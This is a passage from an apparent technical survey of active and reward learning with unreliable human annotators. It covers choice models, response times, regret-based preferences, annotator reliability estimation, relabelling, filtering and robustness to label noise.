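| 0.40 to 0.80 | Asks for the label |

The number of labels grows only with a power of log(1/ε). Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy obtained similar savings in 2021, but nobody knew how to run their algorithm efficiently. Zhu and Nowak's version needs only a series of weighted least-squares fits, which are routine for many models. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) extended the exponential savings to neural networks.

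The bound on the number of labels contains a factor of 1/γ² as well as the logarithm, so the savings are smaller than the logarithm alone would give. This factor is 10,000 when γ is 0.01. Raising γ to 0.1 reduces it to 100, but the penalty for abstaining is then only 0.4, so the classifier will abstain more often.

The guarantee also depends on comparing the learner with the best classifier that must always answer. Zhu and Nowak point out that the gain disappears if that classifier may also abstain. The learner would then have to decide whether a probability lies just inside or just outside the range where abstaining is the better choice, which is as hard as deciding whether it lies just above or below one half.

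Zhu and Nowak's main theorem allows people's answers to be arbitrarily unreliable on any example, and the learner never has to ask about the same example twice. Its strong assumption is that the model can represent the true probability of each answer for every example, though they relax this in an extension. Like the other theorems, it defines the right answer as the one people give more often, so a mistake that most annotators share remains in the result.

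### Why uncertainty can lead a learner to noise

Zhu and Nowak also proved that a learner unable to abstain can waste its budget on noise. They consider any learner that asks about an example whenever it can't tell which answer is more likely. If people are split exactly evenly on some kind of example, the learner will never find a more likely answer, so it will keep asking.

If 999 of every 1,000 posts in a stream are evenly split, a learner that cannot abstain and has a budget of 1,000 questions will ask about nearly every post. There is a 37% chance that it will use up its budget before it asks about any of the other posts, and the answers about the evenly split ones will not have improved its predictions. A learner that can abstain stops asking about the evenly split posts once their range fits within γ of one half. It can then let thousands of them pass without using any questions while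 it waits for the rest.

In general, for any sufficiently large budget B, there is a problem on which every such learner has an excess error of at least order 1/B, while the abstaining learner gets its excess error below any chosen ε. This does not show how often real datasets contain the trap. The excess error is small, at most 0.1% in the example, because the neglected posts are rare, but it would matter more if those posts were the dangerous ones.

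### Insurance against wrong assumptions

Someone starting a labelling project usually can't check which of these conditions the annotators will meet. Nowak proposes dividing the budget into three equal parts. The learner uses the first on questions it chooses and the second on random examples, and trains a classifier on each. It uses the third on random examples that the two classifiers label differently, and keeps the classifier that makes fewer mistakes on them.

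With n labels in total, the learner chooses a classifier whose expected error is at most √(3/n) above that of the better of the two classifiers, whatever the noise is like. For 3,000 labels, that is about three percentage points. If the conditions for fast learning hold, the learner keeps its exponential rate but needs roughly three times as many questions as it would without this safeguard.

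## How can a learner model the person who answers?

Nowak's safeguard works without a model of how people make mistakes. A learner that uses such a model can learn more from each answer, because it can give less weight to answers that are probably guesses. In reward learning, this model is a choice model.

### The rationality parameter

The standard choice model is the Bradley–Terry formula with one extra number, β (beta), called the rationality parameter:

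P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Researchers often call people who follow this formula Boltzmann-rational, after an equation of the same form in physics. When β is 1, the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The table shows the effect of β when the two rewards are one point apart. The last column assumes that the learner initially considered each option equally likely to be better.

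| β | Chance that the person picks the better option | Odds that A is better once the person picks A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 148 to 1 |

In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) concede that the formula misses some subtleties of human decisions, but they use it because it reflects people's tendency to make more mistakes when options are close.

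Choices depend only on β multiplied by the difference in reward. Someone with a β of 2 who values A one point above B is as likely to choose A as someone with a β of 1 who values A two points above B. With a single annotator, the usual solution is to set β to 1 and learn only the rewards, whose scale then includes the annotator's β.

When a learner has several annotators, their relative reliability matters, and the learner can estimate it by giving them all the same comparison. If one annotator picks the better option 73% of the time and another 88%, the second has twice the β of the first. The true β values could be 1 and 2 or 10 and 20, depending on how far apart the options are. Freedman and colleagues tested this in 100 simulations with two annotators whose true β values were 0.01 and 1. The typical error was about 0.25, which is small enough to tell the two annotators apart but too large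 for a precise measurement.

### Allowing for "about equal"

To allow "about equal" answers, Bıyık and colleagues wrote the smallest noticeable difference in reward as a parameter, δ (delta):

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − (r(A) − r(B))))

P(about equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

P(B) has the same form as P(A), with the two rewards swapped. If δ is zero, nobody answers "about equal" and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

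Suppose A is one point better than B. Without an "about equal" option, people pick A 73% of the time and B 27% of the time. With the option, and δ set at one point, they pick A 50% of the time, B 12% of the time, and "about equal" 38% of the time. The option removes more than half of the wrong answers and about a third of the right ones. An "about equal" answer is also evidence for hypotheses under which the two rewards are close.

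Some people call ties much more readily than others, so a learner that uses the same δ for everyone will misread some people's answers. Bıyık and colleagues derived a version in which δ differs between users and the learner estimates it together with the reward.

### Skill and difficulty

In classification, there is no difference in reward to indicate how hard a question is. A model called GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties) therefore gives each question a number of its own. Zhao, Zhang and Sukthankar (2014), in *An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability*, use it for questions with two possible answers:

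P(annotator answers correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × b))

Here a is the annotator's skill and b is the ease of the question. The curve is the same as in the choice model, with ease in place of the difference in reward. An annotator with a skill of 2 answers correctly 88% of the time when the ease is 1, but only 55% of the time when it is 0.1. Skill can also be negative. An annotator with a skill of −2 is right only 12% of the time when the ease is 1, and a learner with an estimate of that skill can reverse the answer.

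Ease is always positive in GLAD, so a skilled annotator does no worse than guessing on even the hardest question. The model therefore cannot represent a trick question that most competent people get wrong.

### What response times add

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence while deciding. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed d, equal to the difference in reward, and the person answers when it reaches a barrier at a distance a on either side. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a simple version with these formulas:

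P(person picks the better option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ad))

average decision time = (a / d) × tanh(ad)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The first formula is the standard choice model with β = 2a, so a cautious person, who has distant barriers, answers more slowly and more consistently.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, derived how much timing could help. They proved that, for simple linear reward models, the error of a learner that uses only choices grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. Using response times as well reduces this to polynomial growth. The last column below applies their formulas to a learner that asks about one pair many times, with a set at 1:

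| Difference in reward | Chance of picking the better option | Average decision time | Answers needed without times, for each one needed with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (no better option) | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 186 |

Between the last two rows, the choices barely change but the decision time halves. Similarly, an online shop can learn little from choices alone when customers skip almost every product it shows them, but a quick skip suggests a stronger dislike than a slow one.

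In this model, a learner can also use response times to separate caution (a) from strength of preference (d). Choices give the product of a and d, and the average choice divided by the average time gives d divided by a. Together, these determine both a and d, provided that the evidence is equally noisy for everyone.

Real response times include reading time, which varies a lot when the options are texts. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only the order of the times, usually within one annotator's answers. It ranks an annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to score the options further apart in the faster ones. With simulated response times, it needed 61–83% of the data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

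When Kaufmann and colleagues tried the method on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowd workers compared texts, real response times were not a useful sign of preference strength. They suspect that the extra tasks in each question, such as justifying the choice, obscured the time spent on the choice itself. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair was a better sign, and using it raised accuracy on a separate test of reward models by 3.0 percentage points. However, agreement is available only when several people answer the same question, whereas response time can be recorded without collecting extra answers.

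### What do people compare in a sequence of actions?

When the options are clips of behaviour, the choice model also needs a rule for scoring a whole clip. Christiano and colleagues, like most researchers since, used the *partial return*, which is the sum of the rewards during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge clips by *regret*, meaning how far the actions fell short of the best ones available. If actions have predictable results,

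regret = value of the starting position − (partial return + value of the final position)

The value of a position is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would collect from there.

Suppose a delivery van loses one point for every step until it reaches its destination, five steps to the east. One clip shows it moving two steps east, and the other shows it moving two steps west:

| | Two steps east | Two steps west |
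|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Value of the starting position | −5 | −5 |
| Value of the final position | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

People should split evenly between the clips if they judge by partial return, but 98% should prefer the van heading for its destination if they judge by regret.

Knox and colleagues tested the two models with a more elaborate delivery game, where the van could also collect coins, hit roadblocks or run into a sheep. They taught people the rules and the value of each event in dollars, then collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. Regret predicted the answers better, with an average log loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This is roughly equivalent to giving the actual answer a probability of 57% instead of 54%, so both models left most of the variation unexplained. Even among pairs with the same difference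 in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more.

Partial return also has a theoretical weakness, because even unlimited comparisons based on it may not determine the best behaviour. Suppose the van gains a point for each step instead of losing one. All two-step clips rise by the same four points, so the predicted choices stay the same and the learner cannot tell the two reward functions apart. But the best behaviour is now to avoid the destination and drive around forever. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret do determine the best behaviour, if the learner knows that people are judging by regret.

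Regret has drawbacks too. People can judge by it only if they can recognise good actions, which is less likely in an unfamiliar task. The learner must also at least approximate the best behaviour for each reward function it considers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), which explores training people to answer as a chosen model predicts, notes that partial return remains attractive because it is simpler and much research already uses it. The choice between the two may matter less for language models, since researchers have derived the main fine-tuning method from each.

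### Estimating reliability without an answer key

If some questions have known answers, a learner can measure each annotator's reliability by counting their mistakes on those questions. Otherwise, it has to rely on how annotators agree with one another. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace this approach to Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, which estimates the right answers and each annotator's error rate together.

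Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each label the same ten posts as "hockey" or "baseball". All three agree on one post. The other two outvote Ben on four posts, Cal on another four, and Ann on one. A simplified round of Dawid–Skene goes as follows:

1. Treat the majority label of each post as provisionally correct.
2. Score the annotators against those labels. Ann matches nine of the ten, and Ben and Cal match six each, so their estimated reliabilities are 90%, 60% and 60%.
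3. Use the reliabilities to recalculate the probability of each label. On the post where Ann answered "hockey" and the others answered "baseball", "hockey" gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and "baseball" gets 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability of "hockey" is therefore 80%, which reverses the majority.

The next round scores the annotators against these new probabilities. Ann stays at about 90%, while Ben and Cal fall to 52%. The rounds repeat until the numbers stop changing. The full method also keeps a separate error rate for each true label, so it can detect someone who labels too many posts "hockey".

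Ann's high score comes entirely from the pattern of agreement. Ben and Cal each agree with Ann on five posts, but with each other on only two. This is good evidence that Ann is reliable if all three make mistakes independently. If Ben and Cal shared a misleading rule of thumb, they would often agree on wrong answers, and the method would rate Ann as unreliable because her correct answers differed from theirs.

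Agreement also cannot show whether the annotators as a group are mostly right or mostly wrong. If every estimated label were reversed and every reliability of 90% became 10%, the result would fit the answers equally well. Starting from the majority vote assumes that most annotators do better than chance.

Zhao and colleagues estimated GLAD's skill and difficulty numbers by the same kind of alternation, and used the results to decide whom to ask next. In a simulation with 24 annotators, their learner reached its best ranking of annotators by skill after about 200 labels beyond the initial 1,500, compared with more than 500 when annotators were selected at random. Erskine and colleagues adapted the idea to people who mark a program's actions right or wrong, updating the estimate of each person's reliability as the marks arrive. With simulated people, the program learned faster in most of their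 tasks when it asked about the most uncertain actions.

### Choosing whom to ask

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that a learner should often ask someone other than the most reliable person, even when everyone costs the same. A perfectly reliable person always picks the better option, so their answers reveal the order of the options but not how much they differ. A less reliable person makes more mistakes when the difference is small, so the learner can use the frequency of mistakes to estimate its size.

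The table gives the information gain from one answer in two situations, each with two equally likely possibilities:

| What the learner needs to find out | Person with β = 1 | Person with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether A is one point better or one point worse than B | 0.16 bits | 0.94 bits |
| Whether A is one point or three points better than B | 0.07 bits | 0.003 bits |

The more reliable person is far more useful for learning which option is better, but the less reliable person gives about 20 times as much information about how much better it is.

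Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 people with β between 0 and 4 who compared restaurants on cleanliness, spiciness and whether they suited vegans. For each of 100 random questions, the learner asked the person whose answer should most improve its estimate. It learned more accurately than learners that always asked the most reliable person or picked one at random. On average, it first asked reliable people, to establish which features were good or bad, and then asked less reliable ones, to measure how much each feature mattered.

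Freedman and colleagues added costs and the option of not asking. In their main example, a program recommends conferences to a student but cannot observe the student's interest in the papers. At each of 1,000 steps, it either recommends a conference or asks one of three professors which type of paper is more relevant. A planning algorithm that chose when and whom to ask did better than the same algorithm with a randomly assigned professor, which usually failed to identify the best conference.

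However, the professors were extreme cases. The first had a β of 0 and guessed at random. The second had a β of 0.01 and would pick the better of two types seven points apart only 52% of the time. The third had a β of 50 and was almost never wrong. Because two of the three were nearly useless, being able to choose between them was bound to help. The rival programs that asked on a fixed schedule were also easy to beat because they based their estimates on the second professor. In principle, that professor's mistakes reveal the size of a difference, but distinguishing a seven-point difference from a five-point one would take on the order of 100,000 answers.

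A second example used medical tests in place of people. The program had to find the best of several COVID-19 vaccines using symptom surveys at $1.20 each, antigen tests at $42 or PCR tests at $62. The more expensive tests were more reliable. The planning algorithm identified the best vaccine with few expensive tests. A program that vaccinated people at every step and never tested anyone scored slightly higher during the trial, but it didn't learn which vaccine worked best.

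A learner can infer the size of a difference from a person's mistakes only if it knows how reliable that person is. If it assumes a β of 1 for someone whose β is really 3, it will mistake a one-point difference for a three-point one. Barnett and colleagues gave their learner the true β values. Both studies also assumed that everyone who answers has the same underlying preferences. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimated reliability could correlate with education or cultural background, in which case the learner would ask some groups too rarely and miss their perspectives.

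### Values or biases?

No amount of data on choices can separate what people value from how they make mistakes, unless the learner makes some assumption about one or the other. Suppose a user picks the slower of two robot movements 88% of the time. At least three explanations fit:

- The user values the slower movement two points more and has a β of 1.
- The user values the faster movement two points more and has a β of −1, which means usually picking the worse option.
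- The user values both equally but has a habit of picking whichever looks more familiar, which is usually the slower one.

All three explanations predict the same choices, so repeating the same question would not help distinguish them. Yet the robot should move slowly if the first is true and quickly if the second is true, while its speed doesn't matter if the third is true. The standard choice model excludes the second explanation by requiring β to be positive, and the third by leaving out habits.

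These assumptions are often reasonable, but the learner can't infer them from the choices alone. The program can easily test for some habits, such as favouring the option on the left, by swapping the positions. It is harder to decide whether a liking for familiar movements is a bias to correct or part of what the user wants. The proofs by Knox and colleagues don't settle this, since they assume the learner already knows how people turn their values into choices.

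### When the choice model is wrong

A choice model can go wrong just by treating a mixed group as one person. Suppose half of the annotators have a β of 5 and half guess. Then 75% of the group's answers favour A whether A is one point better than B or ten points better. A learner that assumes everyone has a β of 1 will conclude that A is about 1.1 points better in both cases. Freedman and colleagues cite a proof that no single Boltzmann model can represent such a mixture, along with several studies in which wrong assumptions about how people answer caused large distortions in the learned rewards.

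Adding detail to an inaccurate model of the annotators can make a learner perform worse. In their simulations, Kaufmann and colleagues also tested a learner that converted response times into preference strengths with a fixed formula. In two of the three simulated settings, the formula had the same form as the one that generated the data and ignored only that some annotators were faster than others, yet the learner did worse than one that ignored response times. Ranking the response times of all annotators together was safer, and did slightly better than ignoring response times.

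If people judge clips by regret but the learner assumes partial return, it will learn the optimal advantage, which is how much worse each step is than the best one, instead of the reward. In the van example, the true reward is −1 for a step east or west, but the numbers that best fit people's choices are 0 for east and −2 for west. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of this confusion. If the destination moved, the true reward would still be correct, but the learned numbers would point the van in the wrong direction.

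A wrong choice model can also make an active learner overlook useful questions. Suppose the learner doesn't know whether the destination is five steps east or five steps west, and could ask someone to compare the same two clips. Under partial return, each clip scores −2 wherever the destination is, so the question has zero information gain and the learner will never ask it. Under regret, the same question has an information gain of 0.87 bits.

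Knox and colleagues saw how much the choice of questions can matter. When they trained the partial-return model on their first batch of human comparisons, it learned a reward function that made the van perform worse than if it had moved at random. They then collected a second batch solely to help that model. With both batches combined, the partial-return and regret models both led to nearly optimal driving, although the regret model still did so more often when trained on small subsets of the data.

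## What should a learner do with an answer it doubts?

Suppose a classifier is 95% sure that a post is about hockey, and an annotator who is right 80% of the time labels it "baseball". If both figures are accurate, there is still an 83% chance that the post is about hockey, so the label is probably wrong. Training on it as though it were certain would probably make the classifier worse, but ignoring it would discard evidence that the classifier may be mistaken.

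A learner can respond in four main ways, and can combine them:

- *Relabelling* means asking other people the same question and combining their answers.
- *Annotator assignment* means sending doubtful questions to the people most likely to get them right.
- *Filtering* means setting a suspect answer aside and choosing the next questions as though nobody had given it.
- *Soft updating* means keeping the answer but letting it change the model less.

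### Asking again

If each annotator is wrong 25% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is wrong when at least two of them are:

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 0.156

This reduces the error rate from 25% to about 16%, but uses three answers per example. The learner can save some of that cost by asking a third person only when the first two disagree, which happens 37.5% of the time. With a budget of 900 answers, the options are:

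| | One answer each | Always three | Third only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples labelled | 900 | 300 | 379 |
| Wrong labels | 225 | 47 | 59 |
| Share wrong | 25% | 16% | 16% |

Relabelling every example is often a poor use of the labelling budget. If two labels are equally likely and each answer is wrong 25% of the time, three answers about three different examples provide 0.57 bits of information in total, while three answers about the same example provide 0.45 bits. The latter figure falls to 0.37 bits if the learner keeps only the majority label and discards whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1.

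Asking again is more useful when the learner has reason to doubt the first answer. For the disputed hockey post, a second annotator with 80% accuracy would provide 0.16 bits of information, compared with only 0.015 bits if the first annotator had agreed with the classifier.

Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, turned this idea into a score that compares old examples with new ones. The score estimates how likely an example's current label is to be right, and the learner asks about the examples with the lowest scores. It is a weighted average of three kinds of estimate:

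- the classifier's probability for the current label
- for each person who has answered, the probability of the current label given that answer
- 1/K, where K is the number of possible labels, which stands for knowing nothing

The weights depend on how closely the classifier and each annotator have agreed with other people's answers. An example with no answers gets the classifier's best guess as its label. The classifier's probability must come from a copy not trained on that example, because a model trained on a wrong label tends to repeat it.

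The table applies the score to four posts, with equal weights and annotators who are right 80% of the time:

| Chance of "hockey", by classifier | Answers so far | Current label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | none | hockey | 0.60 |
| 70% | one "hockey" | hockey | 0.67 |
| 70% | one "baseball" | baseball | 0.53 |
| 50% | three of each | either | 0.50 |

The learner would ask again about the contradicted post before asking about the new one, and would leave the confirmed post alone.

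Goh and Mueller added the 1/K term partly to stop the learner from returning repeatedly to examples that people dispute, since one more answer would settle little. With only two labels, however, an evenly split post like the one in the last row keeps the lowest possible score however many people have answered. The term works better with more labels. If there were four, and the classifier and annotators were evenly split between two of them, the disputed post would score 0.42 and a new post with the same prediction would score 0.38, so the learner would ask about the new one first.

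Goh and Mueller found that ActiveLab trained more accurate classifiers on image and tabular data than many popular methods did, while using far fewer answers. A later test with hired annotators, described below, gave more mixed results.

### Asking someone better

Donmez and Carbonell's proactive learning drops the assumption of a single perfect annotator. The learner chooses the question and the annotator together, weighing the expected benefit of an answer against its price and the chance that the annotator will be wrong or decline.

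The choice between an expert and a cheaper annotator depends on price as well as accuracy. Suppose an expert who never errs charges $10 per answer, and a trainee who is wrong 40% of the time charges $4. For $1,000, the expert provides 100 correct labels, and the trainee provides 150 correct labels and 100 wrong ones. Shafir (2025), in *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, derives a simple rule from such comparisons. The expert is always the better choice if

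trainee's price ÷ expert's price ≥ 1 − trainee's error rate

At these prices, that means an error rate of at least 60%. The real threshold is lower, because wrong labels also do harm. Shafir proposes, but does not test, a way to estimate it before paying anyone. A program groups the unlabelled examples into clusters and treats each example's cluster number as its correct label. It then trains one model on 100 correct labels and another on 250 labels, some deliberately wrong, and adjusts the error rate until the two models are equally accurate.

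When several annotators can each answer only so many questions, the learner has to divide the questions among them. Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, proved that giving the questions the classifier is most uncertain about to the most accurate annotators minimises the highest expected error rate on any question. The proof assumes only that errors become more likely as the classifier's uncertainty rises and less likely as the annotator's accuracy rises.

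Minimising the worst case can still produce more errors in total. Suppose an expert and a novice each have time for one question, and their error rates are:

| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Very ambiguous question | 45% | 50% |
| Moderately hard question | 5% | 30% |

The rule gives the ambiguous question to the expert, so the worst error rate is 45% and the expected number of mistakes is 0.75. Swapping the questions raises the worst error rate to 50% but lowers the expected number of mistakes to 0.55, so the expert's time is better spent on the other question, where expertise makes more difference.

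OLAS, Ahadi and colleagues' full method, also excludes any question for which even the best available annotator's expected error rate exceeds a limit. It then picks the most uncertain of the remaining questions. In simulations on five public datasets, it usually did best, sometimes by a wide margin. On a small heart-disease dataset, its F1 score (a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1) was 0.78, compared with 0.40 for the best competing method. But the simulation made a label wrong whenever its expected error reached 0.2, and OLAS excluded questions above the same limit, so it received almost no wrong labels. Ahadi and colleagues acknowledge that future tests should set the two thresholds independently.

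A test based partly on real answers gave a smaller advantage. It used 700 music clips that 44 crowd workers had sorted into ten genres. The workers had labelled only 9.6% of the possible combinations of worker and clip, so a fitted model supplied the missing answers. These were the average F1 scores over 30 runs:

| Choice of clips | Choice of annotator | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | best-matched | 0.690 |
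| OLAS | best-matched | 0.682 |
| Random | best-matched | 0.677 |
| Entropy | random | 0.671 |
| Random | random | 0.650 |
| Entropy | everyone, with a majority vote | 0.577 |

Matching annotators to clips added about two or three percentage points, whether the clips were chosen by entropy or at random. OLAS's limit on expected errors added nothing here. Majority voting came last, probably in part because asking so many people about each clip left money for far fewer clips.

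Ahadi and colleagues also tried OLAS on real warranty claims at the carmaker Ford, where technicians sort claims into 36 categories in their spare time. The technicians' errors were simulated. OLAS scored 0.103 and the next two methods each scored 0.101, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

OLAS assigns easy questions to people with low estimated accuracy, so they have little chance to show that they can handle difficult ones, and a first estimate that is too low can persist. OLAS also collects only one answer per question, so it can't catch a mistake by comparing answers from different people.

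### Setting suspect answers aside

Some learners try to cover the pool by asking about examples that each represent many similar ones. This tends to work well when labels are few, but it makes wrong labels especially harmful. If an annotator labels a typical photograph of a wolf "dog", the learner treats similar photographs as covered and doesn't ask about them.

Shafir's noise-aware active sampling returns to such regions. After each small batch of answers, a filter separates clean labels from suspect ones, and the learner chooses its next questions as if it had only the clean labels. It asks about a different photograph from the same region instead of repeating the question, because the pool usually contains similar examples and because an annotator who has mislabelled a photograph once is likely to mislabel it again. Shafir notes that the second reason is weaker when several annotators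 are available.

Filters usually rely on disagreement between models or on how training proceeds. Mots'oehli and Baek (2023), in *Deep Active Learning in the Presence of Label Noise*, describe the common approach of training two networks and looking for examples on which they disagree. This helps because networks learn strong patterns before they memorise exceptions. But a large network needs more labels than an active learner has at first, so Shafir trains simple classifiers on image features from a network that has already learned from unlabelled pictures. Two filters use these features:

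- *Cross-validation* trains several classifiers on different parts of the labelled set. A label is suspect if fewer than half of them agree with it.
- *Area under the margin* tracks how far the score of the given label exceeds the best score of any other label during early training. Wrong labels tend to have low margins. To set the cut-off, the program gives some unlabelled images a made-up label and sees what margins a label that must be wrong produces.

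Shafir's version of the margin filter worked with as few as two correct labels per category, whereas the original flagged most labels as wrong. Even Shafir's version sometimes rejected nearly every label when 80% of them were actually wrong. The solution was to return a random share of the rejected labels to the clean set before choosing the next questions.

Noise-aware sampling generally improved the coverage methods that Shafir tested on two image collections when 20%, 50% or 80% of labels had random errors. The gain was small on CIFAR-100N, where people had labelled the images and 40.2% of their labels were wrong. One likely reason is that human errors cluster. A simple classifier could predict from an image's features, with about 65% accuracy, whether people had mislabelled it. Shafir expected about 50% if errors were spread evenly. When the learner returns to a region after a wrong answer,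 it may collect more wrong answers. Shafir therefore gives regions around suspect labels less weight as the estimated error rate rises, so that the learner is less likely to return to them.

Filtering can also do harm if it removes correct answers that differ from the model's predictions. On a set of clothing photographs with about 38% wrong labels, the margin filter's estimate of the error rate was wrong, so Shafir had to supply the known figure. Training on every label, including the suspect ones, then worked better than training on the clean ones alone. A filter may therefore be useful for choosing questions even when it is too unreliable for cleaning the training set.

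### Simulated teachers who make mistakes

Early research on learning from preferences mostly tested its methods with simulated teachers who always preferred the better clip. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, added five imperfect ones, each with a single flaw:

- a *stochastic* teacher, who follows the standard choice model with a rationality parameter of 1
- a *mistaken* teacher, who gives the wrong answer 10% of the time
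- a *skipping* teacher, who declines to answer if both clips are poor
- a *tie-calling* teacher, who calls clips equal if their rewards are close
- a *short-sighted* teacher, who gives more weight to the end of a clip, so that a moment ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last one

Two learning methods trained simulated robots to walk, press a button or sweep an object into a hole. Both did fairly well when every answer was correct, even if teachers skipped questions or called ties, but they often did poorly when teachers made mistakes or answered partly at random. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a 20% drop in performance for PEBBLE, the stronger method, when 10% of the answers were wrong.

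Skips and ties even led to better results than perfect answers on a four-legged walking robot, perhaps because forcing a choice between two nearly equal clips makes a learner exaggerate the difference between them. Lee and colleagues' results are now mainly of historical interest, but later work still used their teachers. *RIME* (2024), for example, tested a more robust method with them.

### Updating less sharply

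If a learner discards every hypothesis that conflicts with an answer, a single mistake can remove the true one, and later answers can't restore it. Weighting hypotheses by probability avoids this, as in the noisy search for a threshold, but how much each answer changes the weights depends on the choice model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person almost never picks an option that is five points worse. If someone does so by pressing the wrong button, the odds between a hypothesis that puts A five points ahead and one that puts B five points ahead shift by a factor of 148. If the choice model also allows for a 10% chance of pressing the wrong button, a single answer can shift the odds by at most a factor of 9.

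Xie and colleagues keep the method of discarding hypotheses but apply it to batches of answers. Each candidate reward function gets one vote for every answer in the batch that it agrees with. With three answers, the strict rule keeps only candidates with three votes. If one answer is wrong, the true reward function gets two votes, so the strict rule discards it. The cautious rule keeps it because it accepts candidates with two or three votes.

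In general, the learner assumes that at most a share γ (gamma) of each batch is wrong, and keeps candidates that agree with at least a share 1 − γ of the answers, rounded down to a whole number of votes. With batches of ten and γ at 20%, a candidate needs eight votes. The learner doesn't have to work out which answers are wrong. Xie and colleagues proved that this rule always keeps the true reward function if the assumption holds.

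That condition is stricter than having the right error rate on average. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, 32% of ten-answer batches will contain more than two errors, and each of these batches will remove the true reward function. Setting γ at 40% reduces the share of batches that remove it to 3%, but each batch then rules out fewer candidates, so the learner needs to ask more questions.

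Xie and colleagues tested batch cutting on six simulated robot tasks, against a reward learner based on PEBBLE. The table gives average scores over five runs on three of the tasks. The second column is the score of a robot that already knew the true reward:

| Task | True reward known | PEBBLE-based, no errors | Batch cutting, no errors | PEBBLE-based, 30% errors | Batch cutting, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
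| Balancing a pole | 149 | 143 | 138 | 43 | 111 |
| Walking | 473 | 444 | 459 | 277 | 417 |
| Standing up | 210 | 107 | 135 | 69 | 107 |

Batch cutting lost much less performance as errors increased. But Xie and colleagues set γ equal to the true error rate, which a real learner would not know. In a separate test on the walking task with 20% errors, raising γ to 30% made little difference, but setting it to zero made performance much worse. Overestimating the error rate therefore seems safer than ignoring it. The simulated errors were also random, so the test doesn't show what happens when people repeatedly make the same mistake.

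### A comparison with hired annotators

*An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (Totakura, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these responses using real people's answers. As mentioned earlier, it also found that Upwork annotators were less accurate on questions chosen by entropy.

They hired people through Upwork to label 3,000 texts from each of three datasets. Each person labelled all 3,000 texts in a set for $120, or four cents a text, and could enter 0 when unsure:

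| | News articles | Financial complaints | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible labels | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Annotators | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Average accuracy | 74% | 79% | 57% |
| Left unlabelled | 3% | 8% | 3% |

The annotators' answers were already on file, so the researchers could reuse them to test eight algorithms. Each algorithm started with 500 correctly labelled texts and trained BERT, a language model from 2018. It could then spend up to 100 units on more labels in each of ten rounds. An answer from the least accurate annotator cost one unit, and answers from more accurate annotators cost more, up to ten units.

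Four algorithms picked annotators at random. One of them chose texts at random, one chose by entropy, and the other two, Coreset and BADGE, favoured variety. Two more, CEAL and ImpOr, looked for the best annotator for each text. The last two, ActiveLab and a 2011 method called Incremental, could send the same text to several people.

No algorithm won throughout:

- On news articles, ActiveLab, Incremental and ImpOr did best. They clearly beat entropy sampling, but their lead over random selection could have been chance (p = 0.08 to 0.13).
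- On complaints, ActiveLab did best, significantly ahead of Incremental and ImpOr.
- On film plots, Incremental did best and ImpOr worst.

Totakura and colleagues repeated the news test with budgets of 50, 200 and 300 units per round. The same three algorithms led each time, and their advantage over random selection became statistically significant. Entropy sampling did poorly, particularly with the two larger budgets.

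They conclude that relabelling is probably better than looking for the single best annotator, but the experiment's invented prices weaken this conclusion. All the annotators had earned four cents per text, yet the experiment charged ten times as much for the most accurate one as for the least accurate. With equal prices, the algorithms that looked for good annotators could have bought many more answers from them.

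It is also unclear why relabelling did well. Totakura and colleagues credit Incremental's success to its accurate labels, but their own counts don't fully support that. The table gives the number of texts each algorithm asked about per round, with the share labelled correctly in brackets:

| | News articles | Financial complaints | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 19 (71%) | 19 (72%) | 20 (57%) |
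| Entropy | 18 (66%) | 19 (67%) | 20 (50%) |
| CEAL | 16 (47%) | 10 (81%) | 17 (82%) |
| ImpOr | 10 (28%) | 14 (32%) | 28 (47%) |
| ActiveLab | 18 (36%) | 19 (42%) | 23 (44%) |
| Incremental | 4 (77%) | 4 (72%) | 4 (74%) |

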